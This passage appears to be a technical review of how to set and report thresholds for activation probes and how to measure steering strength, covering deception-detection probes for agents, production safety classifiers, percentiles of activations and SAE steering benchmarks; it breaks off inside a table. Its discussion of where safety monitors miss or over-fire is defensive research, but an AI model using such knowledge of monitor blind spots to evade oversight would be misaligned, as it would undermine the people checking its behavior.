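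A probe's AUROC can fall while its detection rate at a given threshold rises. Gao retrained a probe that predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, this time optimizing for low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate on test data fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse probe for that purpose. The experiment was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results. A version tuned for a 5% false-positive rate also lowered detection, from 71.9% to 57.4%.

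Probes can still be useful at low false-positive rates. In Gao's test, a classifier that used only the words detected 38% of high-stakes requests at the 5% threshold. Adding a probe raised this to 64%, with a false-positive rate below 1% on the test data.

An AUROC also applies only to the two groups it compares. In every model that Goel and colleagues tested, the probe distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But when they used the same probe's score to predict which corrupted prompts would lead to a wrong final answer, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. The probe's firing is good evidence that the prompt contains an error but no evidence about whether the model will recover from it, though readers could easily take "the error probe fired" to mean that the final answer will be wrong too.

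### From tokens to whole answers

A probe often produces a score for every token, while the people using it want to know about whole answers. Suppose the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of ordinary tokens, so one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds it, and an answer counts as flagged if any of its tokens does. If a share p of tokens exceeds the threshold, an answer has n tokens, and the tokens are independent, then

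share of answers flagged = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, a 500-token answer has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39% chance of containing at least one. To flag only 1% of ordinary 500-token answers, the threshold would have to be at the 99.998th percentile of ordinary token scores, which only one token in 50,000 exceeds.

Real tokens aren't independent, because neighboring tokens share most of their context. If firings always came in blocks of ten neighboring tokens, a 500-token answer would contain 0.05 blocks on average, and only about 5% of answers would be flagged. Gao points out that if we don't know how firings depend on one another, we know only that the rate per answer lies between p and n × p, which here is between 0.1% and 50%.

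The results in *AgentDecept* suggest that false alarms cluster, with most coming from a small number of runs. Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn but detections per run, and the runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a threshold with a 2% false positive rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs. But the probe missed 43% of the runs with false claims at that threshold, so every honest run above it outranks at least those 43%. With an AUROC of 0.979, no more than about 5% of honest runs can therefore be above the threshold. This assumes that the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts printed beside it suggest.

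Measuring the firing rate per answer is safer than calculating it from the rate per token. The researcher computes one score for each ordinary answer, such as the highest score of any token in it, and takes the quantile of those scores. This accounts for the dependence between tokens, but only for answers of similar length.

At a fixed threshold, some probes flag far more ordinary prompts when the prompts are long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe adds up the highest value that each of 20 scoring functions reaches anywhere in the prompt. It flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and, at the same threshold, 82.14% of ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe they selected for further experiments averages over windows of ten tokens and takes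 the highest average. Its false-positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also averages scores over neighboring tokens. The probe is trained on averages over 16 tokens, because otherwise one token with an unusually high score could flag a whole exchange. In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces the 16-token average. The threshold applies to the averaged score, so it would not correspond to the same quantile of single-token scores.

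### How many ordinary examples does a threshold need?

A threshold set on a sample of ordinary examples depends on which examples the researcher happens to draw. If their scores are unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and the false-positive rate on new inputs will be higher than intended.

The most cautious threshold a sample can support is its highest score. Suppose we want to be 95% confident that at most 5% of ordinary inputs exceed it. The threshold is too low only if all m examples in the sample fall below the true 95th percentile. Each does so with probability 0.95, so for independent examples the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5% when

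m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Certifying a 5% false-positive rate takes at least 59 ordinary examples, and certifying a 10% rate takes at least 29.

| False-positive rate to certify with 95% confidence | Minimum number of independent ordinary examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of ordinary cases, the threshold is the highest score among them, which many targets may not reach. More cases allow a lower threshold at the same confidence. With 100, Gao could use the second-highest score for a 5% rate and the fifth-highest for a 10% rate. Taking the 95th percentile of the same 100 cases would put five of them above the threshold instead of one. This threshold is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

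As a rule of thumb, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of examples above the threshold. Yao and Juarez have 100 pictures above their 1% threshold, so the relative error is about 10% and the true rate is probably between 0.9% and 1.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, ten of their 10,000 pictures would be above the threshold, and the typical relative error would be about 30%.

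The 99th percentile in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* is probably estimated from far fewer examples. Goel and colleagues report on 258 outputs per model across three conditions, which implies 86 clean prompts. If they used the same 86 to set the threshold, the 99th percentile lies between the highest and second-highest scores, and one unusual prompt could move it. Showing with 95% confidence that the probe fires on no more than 1% of clean prompts would take at least 299 of them.

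The examples must also be independent, and even a large data set may contain few independent ones. In a test with agents that operate a web application, Gao had many scored actions but only 23 ordinary task types for setting the threshold. Actions within one task type resemble one another, so each type counts as one example. Because 23 is fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% false-positive rate, Gao's rule did not set a threshold, and the monitor never fired although the probe's AUROC was 0.874. The false-positive rate was therefore 0%, but reporting that figure alone would have been misleading because the monitor also detected nothing.

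Even with enough calibration examples, a threshold can miss its intended false-alarm rate. In AgentDojo, Gao set a threshold for 10% false alarms using 100 ordinary cases and calculated with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 8.9%. On the test data, the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test and calibration cases came from the same distribution, so the two sets almost certainly differed. More calibration cases of the same kind would have made the threshold more precise for the calibration distribution, but would not have corrected for that difference.

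The overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of input. With the 5% threshold, a text-based monitor that Gao used for comparison raised false alarms in 2.7% of all ordinary AgentDojo cases. All of these false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

### Why most alarms can be false

If a probe's score is at the 99th percentile of ordinary inputs, only about 1% of inputs without the target score that high. The probability that the target is present, given that score, also depends on what share of inputs with the target score that high and on how common the target is, so it need not be 99%.

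Suppose a probe has a false-positive rate of 1%, detects 90% of targets, and scores 100,000 inputs.

| How common the target is | Targets flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The probe and its threshold are the same in every row. When one input in 1,000 is a target, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Detecting every target would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8% to 9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

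A calibrated probability, unlike a percentile, gives the chance that an input is a target. A probe's outputs are calibrated if, among inputs that receive an output of 0.8, about 80% are targets, and likewise for every other value. Most people would like a score to mean this, but calibration takes labeled examples in the same proportions as in actual use. It is lost when the target becomes more or less common, as in the earlier example where 0.5 came to mean 0.1%. Such a change doesn't affect the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, as long as the ordinary inputs stay the same.

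Calibration, AUROC and the false-positive rate are separate properties. A probe that outputs the target's overall frequency for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every output of a calibrated probe makes it miscalibrated but doesn't change its AUROC. A quantile threshold recomputed from the halved outputs would flag the same inputs as before, so the false-positive rate wouldn't change either.

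### Thresholds in production

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange and can send it to a second classifier that uses more compute. The final decision combines both scores. The system ran in the background for a month on production traffic, without blocking anything. The probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. "The monitor fired" could mean that the probe sent an exchange on or that the system flagged it for refusal, and the two rates differ by a factor of 110.

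To compare classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two of their earlier systems, which used text classifiers without a probe, had thresholds set this way. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Setting the same refusal rate on WildChat therefore didn't give the two systems the same rate on the traffic they were built for, although both rates were below 0.1%.

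Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. Under these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each additional percentage point of false positives brings at least ten points of additional detection. This method is sensible when one knows how harmful each kind of error is. But it doesn't fix the false-positive rate in advance, so readers can learn the rate only if the researchers measure and report it.

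The 8,283 ordinary validation prompts came from real traffic, with personal information removed, and from Gemini's training data. None were about coding. For the test, Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different material, including 33,132 short coding prompts, harmless security questions that look much like attacks, and harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The table shows false-positive rates for the type of probe they selected, with the weights above and with an earlier set that weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5.

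| Harmless test data | False positives, misses weighted 5 | False positives, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Coding prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Security conversations with several turns | 11.48% | 1.64% |

The lower weight reduced false positives everywhere but raised the share of short attacks that the probe missed from 8.6% to 16.7%. Which column is better depends on how bad you consider a missed attack compared with a false alarm.

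The rates at the bottom of the table are also the least certain. The 11.48% figure fits 7 out of 61 conversations, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Even so, the rate is far above the one for short coding prompts. The same threshold is at about the 99th percentile of scores on short coding prompts, but only about the 89th percentile of scores on harmless conversations about security.

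## Which activations should count as natural, and where do quantiles mislead?

A percentile ranks a value only against one reference set, which is why the same probe threshold could rank so differently among different kinds of harmless prompts. Critics also object that ranks stop at the largest value in the data, that extreme quantiles take a lot of text to measure, and that a rare activation may have little effect. The behavior a safety researcher cares about may also be too rare to appear in the reference set.

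### One projection, several percentiles

Suppose 1% of tokens in web text have a projection above 10, as in the invented example, but 20% of tokens in agent transcripts do, because the direction is related to tool use. A projection of 10 is then at the 99th percentile of web text and the 80th percentile of agent transcripts. In a pooled set with nine web tokens for every agent token, the share above 10 is the weighted average, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, which puts 10 at about the 97th percentile.

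Lu and colleagues place the ordinary assistant's average near the 25th percentile of their responses, but that percentile depends on the mix of responses, almost all of which come from role-played characters. They generated 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles and only 1,200 for the assistant. The same value would be near the middle of the assistant's own responses. They also scale steering vectors by the average norm on a public collection of real chats, so their percentiles and steering strengths are based on different text.

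A prompt's layout and wording also affect which features are active. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), features for legal terminology and for the rules in user agreements were highly active when the prompt included an instruction and absent when it didn't. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's context or the format around it altered the set of active features more than small local edits did. A chat model's natural activations may therefore be distributed differently on bare web text than on the same text inside a chat.

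Even within one conversation, the choice of tokens can make a big difference. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* measured activation norms on ten collections of text, three quarters of the way through each model. The table shows the standard deviation of the norm as a share of its mean.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 140% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
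| Llama-3.1-8B, without chat training | 126% | 8.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 479% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 100% | 52.7% | 21.1% |

In Gemma, subject matter also had a large effect. At the last prompt token, the figure ranged from 17% for medical questions to 88% for scientific papers.

Because of these differences, researchers should name the reference set they use. They needn't give up percentiles, since averages and standard deviations also depend on a reference set. The set should suit the claim. If a researcher steers a chatbot while it writes its answers, the natural comparison is with tokens it generates in ordinary chats. Broad web text is a better choice for a claim about how rare a feature is in general. When the choice is debatable, computing the percentile on two sets shows whether the conclusion depends on which set is used.

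### Massive activations

The large spread over all prompt tokens comes largely from the first few tokens, especially the first. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured a norm of about 593 for the first token in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, roughly 14 times the norm of later tokens. The value was identical for eight different prompts because each began with the same marker, and the model had processed nothing else at that point.

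One such token can produce figures like those in the table. If a prompt has 49 tokens of norm 1 and one of norm 14, the mean norm is 1.26 and the standard deviation is 1.82, or 144% of the mean. Steering at "half the mean norm" would then add a vector with 63% of an ordinary token's norm.

The long norm comes from a few extreme entries in the activation vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest entry of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. Only four of roughly 40,000 entries were this extreme. They occurred in two fixed dimensions of the vector, on the first token and on the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

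A single entry of this size can distort projections onto an unrelated direction. If v has a component of 0.01 at that position, the entry contributes 26 to the projection, more than the maximum of 19 in the invented example.

Including the first token can greatly inflate standard deviations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that up to 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations lies along one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token lowered that direction's share from 97% to 3%. If the variance in all other directions stayed the same, the total variance fell to about 3% of its original value, and the standard deviation along a typical direction became almost six times smaller. An edit of 13 standard deviations, measured on ordinary tokens, would be only about 2 standard deviations if first tokens were included.

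Leaving out the first token doesn't work for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance afterwards. Filtering by norm is more general. In the same paper's tests on public SAEs of Qwen models, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers tested. Few activations therefore lie between these cutoffs, so the exact choice hardly matters at those layers.

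Massive activations distort quantiles less than standard deviations, but they can still distort high quantiles. If 0.8% of tokens have massive activations and all of them project far above the rest, the median barely moves. But the 99th percentile of the pooled set becomes the 99.8th percentile of ordinary tokens, and the 99.9th percentile falls among the massive activations.

The problem also varies with depth and architecture. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. Blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign, so only the layers in between need a filter. Changing how a model normalizes its activations can also suppress the extreme values without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language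 Models* (2026) studied models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute. It found that the tokens that attract the most attention had lower and less stable magnitude rankings, so a cutoff based on size may be less dependable in these models.

It is reasonable to leave these tokens out when measuring a natural range, but not to force them into that range afterwards. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that setting the four extreme entries in LLaMA2-7B to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual values changed almost nothing. These extreme values are a natural and necessary part of the computation, though they carry little information about the text.

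### Beyond the largest observed value

Every projection above the reference set's maximum gets the same percentile, whether it is slightly higher or ten times as high. Dividing the projection by a high quantile distinguishes these cases. In the invented example, the 99.9th percentile is 14, so a projection of 42 is 3 times that value.

| Final projection | Percentile | Ratio to the 99.9th percentile | Ratio of distances from the mean |
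|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.9th | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | Above every value | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 42 | Above every value | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 200 | Above every value | 14.3 | 16.5 |

The last column divides the projection's distance from the mean by the 99.9th percentile's distance from the mean:

(p − 2)/(14 − 2)

The ratio of distances is safer for projections, because their zero point has no special meaning. Suppose every activation in a layer shared an offset that raised all projections by 50. The same edit would end at 92 and the 99.9th percentile would be 64, so the simple ratio would drop from 3.0 to 1.4, even though the edit would be just as extreme. The ratio of distances would still be 3.3. For an SAE feature, zero means inactive, so the simple ratio works.

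The 99.9th percentile is a better reference value than the maximum because it doesn't keep growing as researchers search more text. Measuring it for a projection also takes little text, since a sample of 100,000 tokens has 100 values above it.

### How much text does an extreme quantile need?

By the rule of thumb for probe thresholds, 100 tokens above a quantile determine the share above it to within about 10%. To have that many above the 99.99th percentile of a projection takes a million independent tokens, which is not much. SAE features need far more text, because most tokens tell us nothing about how strong their firings are. If a feature fires on a share r of tokens, measuring its 99.99th percentile among firing tokens requires

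tokens needed = 100/(r × 0.0001)

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that edit a text so that it activates a chosen feature, offers a realistic range for r. It used only Gemma features that fire between 0.001% and 2% of the time, and the table covers that range.

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Tokens for the 99th percentile of firings | Tokens for the 99.99th percentile of firings |
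|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500,000 | 50 million |
| 0.01% (the invented feature) | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 billion | 100 billion |

Many research groups can't scan ten billion tokens. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) took several days per model to scan a million documents for feature activations, and about eight days for Gemma 3 27B. If those documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the scan covered a billion tokens, a tenth of the number required for the invented feature.

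The value of a quantile can be easier to estimate than the share above it. The invented feature's 99.99th percentile among firings is 9.2, and a 10% error in the share moves this value by only about 0.1, or 1%. With ten firings above the quantile instead of 100, which would take only a billion tokens to collect, the error would be about 0.3, or 3%. The error would be larger if the tail were heavier, or if the firings clustered in a few documents and so provided less independent information. For a rare feature, it is often more sensible to measure the 99th percentile of firings and state larger activations as multiples of it.

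### Rare activations and large effects

A high percentile means that an activation is unusual in the reference set, which readers may take to mean that it has a strong influence on the output. For SAE features, the two often come apart. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated features that track the input from features that drive the output. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to score the next token, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. They then computed two scores:

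- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list.
- The output score is roughly the probability that the best-ranked token on the list reaches when one amplifies the feature after a neutral prompt.

They tested 100 features in every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Early layers mostly had input features, and output features appeared mainly in the last third of the model. One layer-8 feature responded reliably to the word "primary" (input score 0.82) but had an output score near zero. Strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

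On an existing steering benchmark, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, but they are comparing with lower scores from the benchmark's original paper. They also measured the output score with an edit ten times the activation of the prompt's strongest feature. The score therefore measures a feature's effect when amplified, which may differ from its effect at natural strength.

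A feature's natural activity is also a poor guide to the side effects of steering with it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added 300 features, one at a time, in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature changed the output across contexts and how much it disturbed other features in a later layer. Firing frequency and activation strength each predicted these outcomes worse than a broader set of measures that left out activation strength. That set included how close a feature's decoder vector lies to others and how much the vector directly changes next-token scores. It improved rank correlation over firing frequency by between 0.19 (Gemma-2-2B) and 0.45 (Llama-3.1-8B). The best single predictor differed between models, so firing frequency has no simple replacement.

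Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found the smallest steering coefficient at which each refusal-related feature raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder vectors have many close neighbors tended to need smaller coefficients. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between the required coefficient and the average similarity to the 50 nearest neighbors was −0.55. A likely reason is that steering one feature also moves the activation along its neighbors' directions. The neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than those of hard-to-steer features.

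This prediction needs no reference text, only the SAE's weights, but it ranks features without giving the coefficient each one needs. The correlation was only −0.22 at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and it was close to zero among the Qwen3-8B features that reached the target. Part of the variation between layers may come from the unit used for the coefficients. Khan and colleagues attribute the output's collapse at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B to an activation norm of about 188, against 75 at layer 22, which made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong.

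Percentiles still describe how unusual an activation is, but they don't measure its effect. These results count against choosing a feature for steering because it fires strongly on the right text, or assuming that an edit is harmless because it ends at a common value. Only intervening on the model can show whether the feature steers well or the edit is harmless.

### Missing from the reference set

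If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, a reference set of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no example. The activations behind the misbehavior would then lie outside the measured natural range, and someone might call a steering experiment unrealistic for reaching them, even though a model with many users will eventually have such a conversation.

The same happens with single features. In ten million tokens, the invented feature's highest activation would typically be 7.5. In a billion tokens, about 55 firings would exceed that value. Activations "above every natural value" in the smaller set therefore occur dozens of times in the larger one.

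Small reference sets can miss a feature altogether. Of the 75 features that Khan and colleagues studied at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 59 never fired on their 99 reference prompts. Yet all but two of the 75 reached the target when steered, so at least 57 of the features with no natural activation in the set could still change the model's behavior. (They had already discarded features with little effect on the output, so this says nothing about how common such features are.)

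A narrow reference set can also make ordinary activations look unnatural. If the set contained only coding conversations, much of what Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations would fall outside the natural range, even though nobody had edited those activations. Removing odd or disturbing texts to "clean" a reference set has the same effect, and it removes the cases that are most important for a monitor to recognize.

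"Outside the natural range" should mean only that the value didn't occur in a particular sample of text, whose source and size are stated. To test whether the model can reach that value without intervention, a researcher can search for a prompt that produces it, for example with text-editing methods like those *ContextBench* tests. Finding one shows that the model can reach the value, but a failed search is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better search might succeed.

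### How the other measures compare

Alternatives to quantiles avoid some of these problems and share others. The multivariate distance in the table is the Mahalanobis distance, which In-Distribution Steering uses. Its square, D², is the sum of the squared distances along independent directions, with each distance measured in standard deviations.

| Problem | Quantile | Standard deviations | Share of the norm | Multivariate distance |
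|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the reference set | Strong, especially in the tails | Strong, and a few massive activations can dominate | Weaker, if one leaves out massive activations | Strong, and massive activations can dominate |
| Distinguishes a slight excess from a huge one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent tokens needed | A million for the 99.99th percentile of a projection, billions for a rare feature | About 1,000 for a bell-shaped projection, more for a heavy tail | About 100 generated tokens in most chat models | At least as many as there are dimensions, and preferably many times more |
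| Predicts the effect on the output | No | No | Not by itself | No |
| Can show that an activation is impossible | No | No | No | No |

Measuring steering strength as a share of the norm needs so few tokens because generated tokens have similar norms. Their standard deviation is 12.5% of the mean, so 100 independent tokens are enough to estimate the mean norm to within about 1%. But a share of the norm ignores how much activations naturally vary along the steering direction. Measuring strength in standard deviations along that direction accounts for this variation, though it suits roughly bell-shaped projections much better than SAE features.

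Multivariate distance can detect an unnatural combination of values that each look normal, which separate quantiles cannot. However, when there are many dimensions, it can miss an extreme change along one direction. If activations follow a bell curve in 4,096 independent directions, the squared distance D² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. An edit of 13.3 standard deviations along v adds only about 177 to the D² of a token that was average along v. The token's distance would then typically be near the 97th or 98th percentile, even though its projection onto v is far above any natural value.

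A limit at the 95th percentile of distance would let an otherwise typical token move about 12 standard deviations along v, compared with about 5 if only 100 directions were used. This may partly explain why In-Distribution Steering worked worse when Vogels and colleagues kept more directions.

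## What must a paper report for its results to be compared?

No measure of an activation predicts what an edit will do, so researchers usually compare steering methods by their output. They try several strengths of each method, have a language model grade the text, and report the best grade. The result depends on which strengths they tried, which features they picked and how they combined the grades.

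### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of SAE features on the website Neuronpedia. Each method has to detect a concept in text and steer the model to write about it.

For steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept. A judge model grades every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), relates to the instruction (i) and is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

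overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer's overall score is 0 if any of its grades is 0, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Average grades can be misleading because the benchmark combines each answer's grades before averaging over answers. If half the answers get 2 for containing the concept and 0 for following the instruction, and the other half get the reverse, the concept and instruction grades each average 1, but the overall score is 0.

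The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute. ReFT-r1, the benchmark's own method, trains one direction to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
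| SAE feature, chosen by AUROC on labeled text | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did badly on both tasks, but for different reasons. Using labeled examples to choose the feature almost fixed the detection problem, so many of the original descriptions must have been poor, but it didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE features, so a good detection score is no reason to expect good steering.

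Wu and colleagues state strength as a multiple of the direction's maximum activation. They tried 14 multiples from 0.2 to 5, used five instructions to pick the best one for each concept and method, and reported the score on the other five. This search makes the unit less important, because a lower multiple can offset a maximum that is 20% too high. When they took the SAE maximums from their own test data instead of Neuronpedia, the average score fell only from 0.165 to 0.152.

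The search can't find the best strength if it lies outside the range tested. One method in the benchmark, the supervised steering vector, scored 0.026. Its published sample is gibberish even at a multiple of 0.2, the weakest setting available. Unlike the other directions, this vector was not scaled to length 1, and its length enters the formula twice, through the maximum activation and through the vector itself. Doubling the vector's length therefore makes the edit four times as long. The low score may reflect the range of strengths more than the method.

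### What changed in the 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got a much better result for SAEs. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with features they had chosen and labeled themselves scored about the same as AxBench's published result for LoRA, though still worse than prompting.

They took the labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then looked for the feature and tag that matched best.

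The usual score for such a match is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of tagged posts found). F1 depends on how common the tag is. In AxBench, adding ordinary passages until only about 1% contained the concept lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAE features, at one layer of the smaller model. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore used a calibrated F1, which computes the score as if every tag had the same frequency π₀. If a feature finds a share t of the tagged posts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the formula reduces to

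calibrated F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π₀)/π₀)

The choice of π₀ can reverse a ranking, as two invented features show.

| Assumed frequency of the tag, π₀ | Broad feature: finds 80%, wrongly flags 1% | Narrow feature: finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.1%, which favors features that rarely fire on the wrong topic. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and dropped features with a very low output score, which is Arad and colleagues' measure of how well a feature promotes its own tokens. They then took the 50 best matches.

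They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept. Their search was more thorough, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per feature, but when they ran it on 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. Better strengths alone therefore don't explain the reversal. The kind of edit doesn't explain it either, because they clamped features, and clamping did worse than adding in AxBench (0.088 against 0.165).

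Feature choice explains more, since the selected features steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels. Filtering by output score improved steering only modestly.

The new labels also made the task easier. Prompting scored higher with them too, and it doesn't use features, so simpler concepts must raise every method's score. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, which was scored on AxBench's harder concepts and might also have done better on a simple one like "baseball". Easier labels don't explain all of the features' improvement, though, because the gap between features and prompting on the concept grade nearly closed.

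Scoring probably contributed little, because both papers use the same three grades and the same harmonic mean. The judge does make mistakes that lower the scores of features that work. It gave a concept grade of 0 to a feature for Spain for a code comment in Spanish, and to a feature for training for an answer full of the word "hypertrophy".

The two papers' results are compatible. AxBench sampled features with automatic labels, and its result describes what someone gets by picking a feature from a public list. Jørgensen and Hansen show how well the best-labeled features can do in one model, but they failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs.

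### The slope of the curve

Reporting only the best strength discards everything the researchers learned at the others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, summarized a range of strengths by a slope instead. They used 40 sets of questions with two answers, one of which shows a behavior such as seeking power. The model's propensity m is its raw score (logit) for that answer minus its raw score for the other. They measured m at seven multipliers of the steering vector, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability. Since the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the slope works out to

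s = [1.5(m₁.₅ − m₋₁.₅) + (m₁ − m₋₁) + 0.5(m₀.₅ − m₋₀.₅)] / 7

If the response is linear, the two outermost strengths account for 64% of the slope. A model is also most likely to behave oddly at those strengths. Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ranges of strengths and found the same overall trends.

An average slope can hide opposite effects. If steering works on half the questions with a slope of 3 and backfires on the rest with a slope of −1, the average is still 1. In several of Tan and colleagues' data sets, steering moved almost half the questions in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was labeled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in training.

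Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under different prompts, such as one telling the model that humans were watching it. These vectors differed in length, so they rescaled each one to the length of the vector from the standard prompt. This makes comparisons fair within a behavior, but vectors for different behaviors or models can still differ in length.

Braun later ranked 36 behaviors by slope without dividing by vector length, so differences in length could affect the ranking. Braun found that steering works more reliably when the differences between matching and non-matching activations point the same way across training examples. This agreement also makes the average difference, which is the steering vector, longer. If many differences have length L and an average pairwise cosine similarity of a, their mean has a length of about L√a. Raising a from 0.16 to 0.64 doubles the vector's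 length from 0.4L to 0.8L, which by itself would double the slope. Length may therefore account for part of the link between agreement and slope, but it can't explain why fewer questions would move in the wrong direction, because lengthening a vector doesn't reverse it.

### Potency and efficacy

A steep slope has two possible causes. The effect may need little strength, or it may eventually become very large. Pharmacologists call these potency and efficacy, and they read both from a dose-response curve. A common form is

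r(α) = r₀ + (r∞ − r₀) / (1 + (m/α)ᵏ)

where r₀ is the response without steering, r∞ is the plateau, k sets the steepness, and m is the midpoint, the strength that produces half the full effect. A lower midpoint means higher potency. The next table uses k = 1 and r₀ = 0 for three invented vectors.

| Vector | Plateau | Midpoint | Effect at strength 1 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 3.6 | 20 | 36 |
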